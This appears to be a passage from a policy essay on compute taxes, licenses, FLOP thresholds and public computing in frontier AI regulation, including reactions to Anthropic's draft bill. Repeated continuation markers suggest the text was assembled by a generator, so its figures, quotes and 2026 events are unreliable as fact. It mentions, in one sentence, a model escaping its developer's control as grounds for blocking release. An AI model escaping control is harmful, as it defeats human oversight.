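| 100% tax, leader raises another $5 billion | $7.5 billion | $50 million | 150-fold |
| License that costs each company $20 million a year | $9.98 billion | $80 million | 125-fold |
| No tax on the first $1 billion, 100% above that | $5.5 billion | $100 million | 55-fold |
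| Cap of $5 billion per company | $5 billion | $100 million | 50-fold |

A license is hard on small companies because it costs the same whatever a company's size, and waiting for approval adds to the expense. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company could release an advanced model, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). A three-month wait would use up a quarter of a start-up's annual budget before the new model earned anything, while a leading company could keep selling its older models.

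The cap narrows the gap between the start-up and the leader most, and the start-up can keep growing after the leader has to stop. Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure grew more than fourfold a year between 2023 and late 2026. At that rate, the start-up would reach the $5 billion cap in less than three years. Regulators would then have to watch another company at the cap.

The progressive tax falls between the flat tax and the cap. If the leader raised another $5 billion, it would have 80 times as much compute as the start-up, compared with 150 times under the flat tax.

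### Who can afford the frontier now?

The cost of a single training run no longer keeps newcomers out. At the rental price and efficiency in the earlier example, 10^26 FLOP costs about $220 million, and most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 used less compute than that. The research before the run costs more, and it took most of OpenAI's $5 billion research compute budget in 2024.

Martin Casado, a partner at the venture capital firm a16z, thinks start-ups can raise enough to compete with the giants, though his firm makes its money by investing in start-ups. In a discussion with other partners, reported in ifeng's *知名风投a16z：过去75年的“创新方法论”，AI已经彻底改写* (2026), he argued that ten years ago a start-up with $1 billion would have hired more programmers than it could coordinate, but that 20 people can now spend the money effectively.

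Belfield wrote in 2024 that no start-up could raise the hundreds of billions of dollars he expected frontier training to require by 2030. Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees founded in 2021, had signed about $637 billion in long-term computing commitments by October 2026, according to Huxiu's *Anthropic 的硅谷往事* (2026). Its revenue was $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, up from $4.6 billion in all of 2025.

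But Anthropic needed help from the tech giants. The cryptocurrency exchange FTX had provided $580 million of its early funding and then collapsed. In 2023, Amazon agreed to invest up to $4 billion and Google $2 billion. According to Huxiu, Anthropic had to spend most of that money on the two companies' cloud services and chips. A tax that made computing more expensive would probably push more start-ups into similar deals.

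### Would a 10^25 FLOP line catch start-ups?

On October 16, 2026, Politico published a draft AI safety bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. David Sacks objected the next day to its threshold of 10^25 FLOP. He said some of the ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies, but the bill would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley" and damage start-ups (24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026)). On November 30, he added that the threshold was about a hundredth of the frontier level, which he estimated at roughly 10^27 FLOP, and that richer companies could absorb the costs more easily (EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*).

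Investors had made similar complaints about SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. According to a16z's *SB 1047 what you need to know with Anjney Midha*, fees and fines on developers would have paid for the bill's new regulator.

Sacks is right that many start-ups will be able to afford 10^25 FLOP. It costs about $22 million today, and if the computing that chips deliver per dollar grows 1.4-fold each year, it will cost about $4 million in five years. But he may overstate how far the frontier is above that level. The largest training run with a public estimate used 5×10^26 FLOP, and a threshold of 10^26, as in California's current law, would not cover most of Anthropic's 2026 models.

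The proposal behind the bill also has a test based on company size. In its Advanced AI Framework, Anthropic (2026) recommends covering only developers that exceed the FLOP threshold and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, called the draft bill "a translation of those ideas into legislative language" (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*). If the final bill keeps both tests, a start-up that spends $22 million on a training run and has little revenue will be exempt.

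Chen Yuli (2026), in *一份秘密草案背后，AI巨头的野心藏不住了*, counts only five companies that meet both tests today: OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and xAI. Chen adds that once later entrants meet both tests, they will have to set up the safety teams, outside evaluations and reporting systems that the leaders already have.

That makes the objection more convincing for medium-sized companies. Under the framework, a software company that earns $600 million from AI and trains one specialized model above 10^25 FLOP would have the same basic duties as OpenAI. It would have to publish a risk report every six months, hire an independent evaluator and maintain a security program that could withstand both insiders and outside attackers. The framework's definition also leaves open whether a company that adapts someone else's large model must count the FLOP used to train the original.

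In August, two months before the draft leaked, Amodei answered Sacks' broader accusation of "regulatory capture," meaning that Anthropic wants rules only it can easily follow. He wrote that Anthropic tries to "disadvantage (slow down) frontier AI companies while *advantaging* smaller competitors," often by exempting companies with low revenue or spending. He thinks AI tends to concentrate economic power anyway because powerful models need so much compute. Kahn sides with Amodei and points out that San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants despite food safety rules, though he concedes that large chains probably find the rules easier to follow.

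Safety advocates had the opposite complaint about the draft. The government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The danger would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court, which would have to consider the harm to the developer and would decide "without deference" to the department or the evaluators.

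Anthropic's draft bill would keep compliance cheap partly by weakening inspections. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, reports that evaluators could certify themselves. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, expects them to compete by offering the least bothersome audits at the lowest price. Licensing evaluators would make this kind of competition harder but could raise prices for smaller developers.

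### Universities, safety researchers and open models

A university lab has fewer ways to cope with a tax than a start-up, which can raise money by selling shares. At October 2026 prices, a $100,000 grant rents eight H100s for about six months. A 100% tax would cut that to about three. Even without the tax, the chips would perform less than 1/2,000 of the computation in a 10^26 FLOP training run in those six months.

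Costlier training would affect some safety researchers more than others. Those who test finished models often need access to the models more than they need chips, and Anthropic's framework would give independent evaluators access to a developer's most capable models. Researchers who compare training methods have to train many models, so a tax could halve the number of experiments they run.

Safety teams inside the leading companies have far more compute but may have to compete for it with paying customers. Steven Sinofsky of a16z described a large company that gave business customers priority and left its own product teams in an "AI famine" (ifeng). Safety teams could run short of compute in the same way, unless a law reserved some for them, as the AI Futures Project proposes.

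Outside researchers also rely on open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. A tax could be especially hard on the developers of these models, because other companies can run the models for customers without paying the developers. Amodei says open models only partly solve the problem of concentrated power, since they still take compute to train and run.

The Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit that releases its models, training data and code, trained a model with 32 billion parameters on about six trillion tokens in 2025. That takes roughly 1.2×10^24 FLOP by the usual rule of thumb. Renting that much compute would cost about $2.5 million at the earlier example's prices, or $5 million with a 100% tax. The run is far below Anthropic's proposed line, but MIRI's cap of 10^24 FLOP would have banned it. So a cap protects small developers only if it is well above what they can afford.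 A higher cap would help open-weight developers catch up with the leaders, but anyone could then download the more capable models they released.

### Exemptions and rising thresholds

The Carnegie Endowment (2025) would apply rules to companies rather than models, for example to those whose annual spending on AI research or compute passed a certain amount. A university or start-up could then train a model without first working out whether the model's FLOP count made the institution a frontier developer.

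An exempt company could train a dangerous model. Suppose a start-up with little revenue spends $660 million on one training run and $200 million on all its other research. These add up to less than $1 billion, so Anthropic's framework wouldn't cover the company. But the run could use 3×10^26 FLOP, 30 times the framework's compute threshold. A lower spending limit would catch this company, along with many that pose less danger. Companies might also split their spending among affiliates to stay under the limit, unless the law counted the affiliates together.

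Another option is to raise the FLOP threshold over time. Belfield says governments intended the 10^26 threshold to rise so that it would affect only a few frontier systems. LawAI agrees that governments will need to update thresholds. It compares them to speed limits, which are useful even though nothing special happens at exactly 65 miles per hour.

But better training methods are a reason to lower the threshold. If a threshold of 10^25 FLOP rose fivefold a year with the size of frontier runs, it would reach about 10^27 in three years. If methods improved threefold a year over the same period, a capability that takes 10^25 FLOP today would take about 4×10^23, far below the new threshold. A rising threshold would spare start-ups from duties meant for the leaders, but it would also let more of them build what only the leaders can build today. Anthropic's framework acknowledges that dangerous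 models may need fewer FLOP in future and suggests that a threshold based on capabilities might make sense in that case. It also proposes that a government agency review the criteria at least once a year.

### Public computing

Governments can also give researchers computing time. In January 2024, the U.S. National Science Foundation launched a pilot of the National AI Research Resource, which offers academics computing time from federal agencies and private companies. California's 2025 AI safety law set up a group to plan CalCompute, a public computing cluster, but left its funding to later budgets.

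Existing public systems are small by the standards of frontier developers. Isambard-AI, a British supercomputer that opened fully in 2025, has 5,448 Nvidia chips that are each about as fast as an H100. If a single training run used the whole machine at 35% of peak speed, it would take two months to perform 10^25 FLOP and 20 months to perform 10^26. The machine is useful for safety experiments and for running open models, but it can only give universities far less research compute than a leading company has.

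A compute tax could pay for much more. In the earlier estimate, a 50% tax on data center spending would raise about $320 billion a year. One percent of that would rent about 133,000 H100s for a year at October 2026 prices, or 24 times as many chips as Isambard-AI has. In a shortage, though, the government would bid for the same chips as start-ups and could push up the rent start-ups pay.

Public compute could also speed up the research that the tax was meant to slow. The government could reserve it for safety research, but officials would struggle to tell safety research from other research, as they would under the AI Futures Project's rule.

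Belfield suggests a much larger public role, in which the United States, its allies and private companies would carry out frontier training together. He argues that a joint project could be safer and more legitimate than projects run by technology companies or individual countries. But it would eventually absorb the remaining frontier projects, leaving one developer instead of today's few.

Smaller countries would have to trust the US government to share the results. In June 2026, the Trump administration temporarily restricted foreign access to Anthropic's Fable 5 model. Kahn reports that this helped prompt the British government to study the harm that losing access to frontier models would do. Britain plans to spend £1.1 billion on AI hardware. Even if all of that went on H100s at their 2025 price, it would buy fewer than 50,000, which would provide about 3% of the computing power OpenAI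 had at the end of that year.
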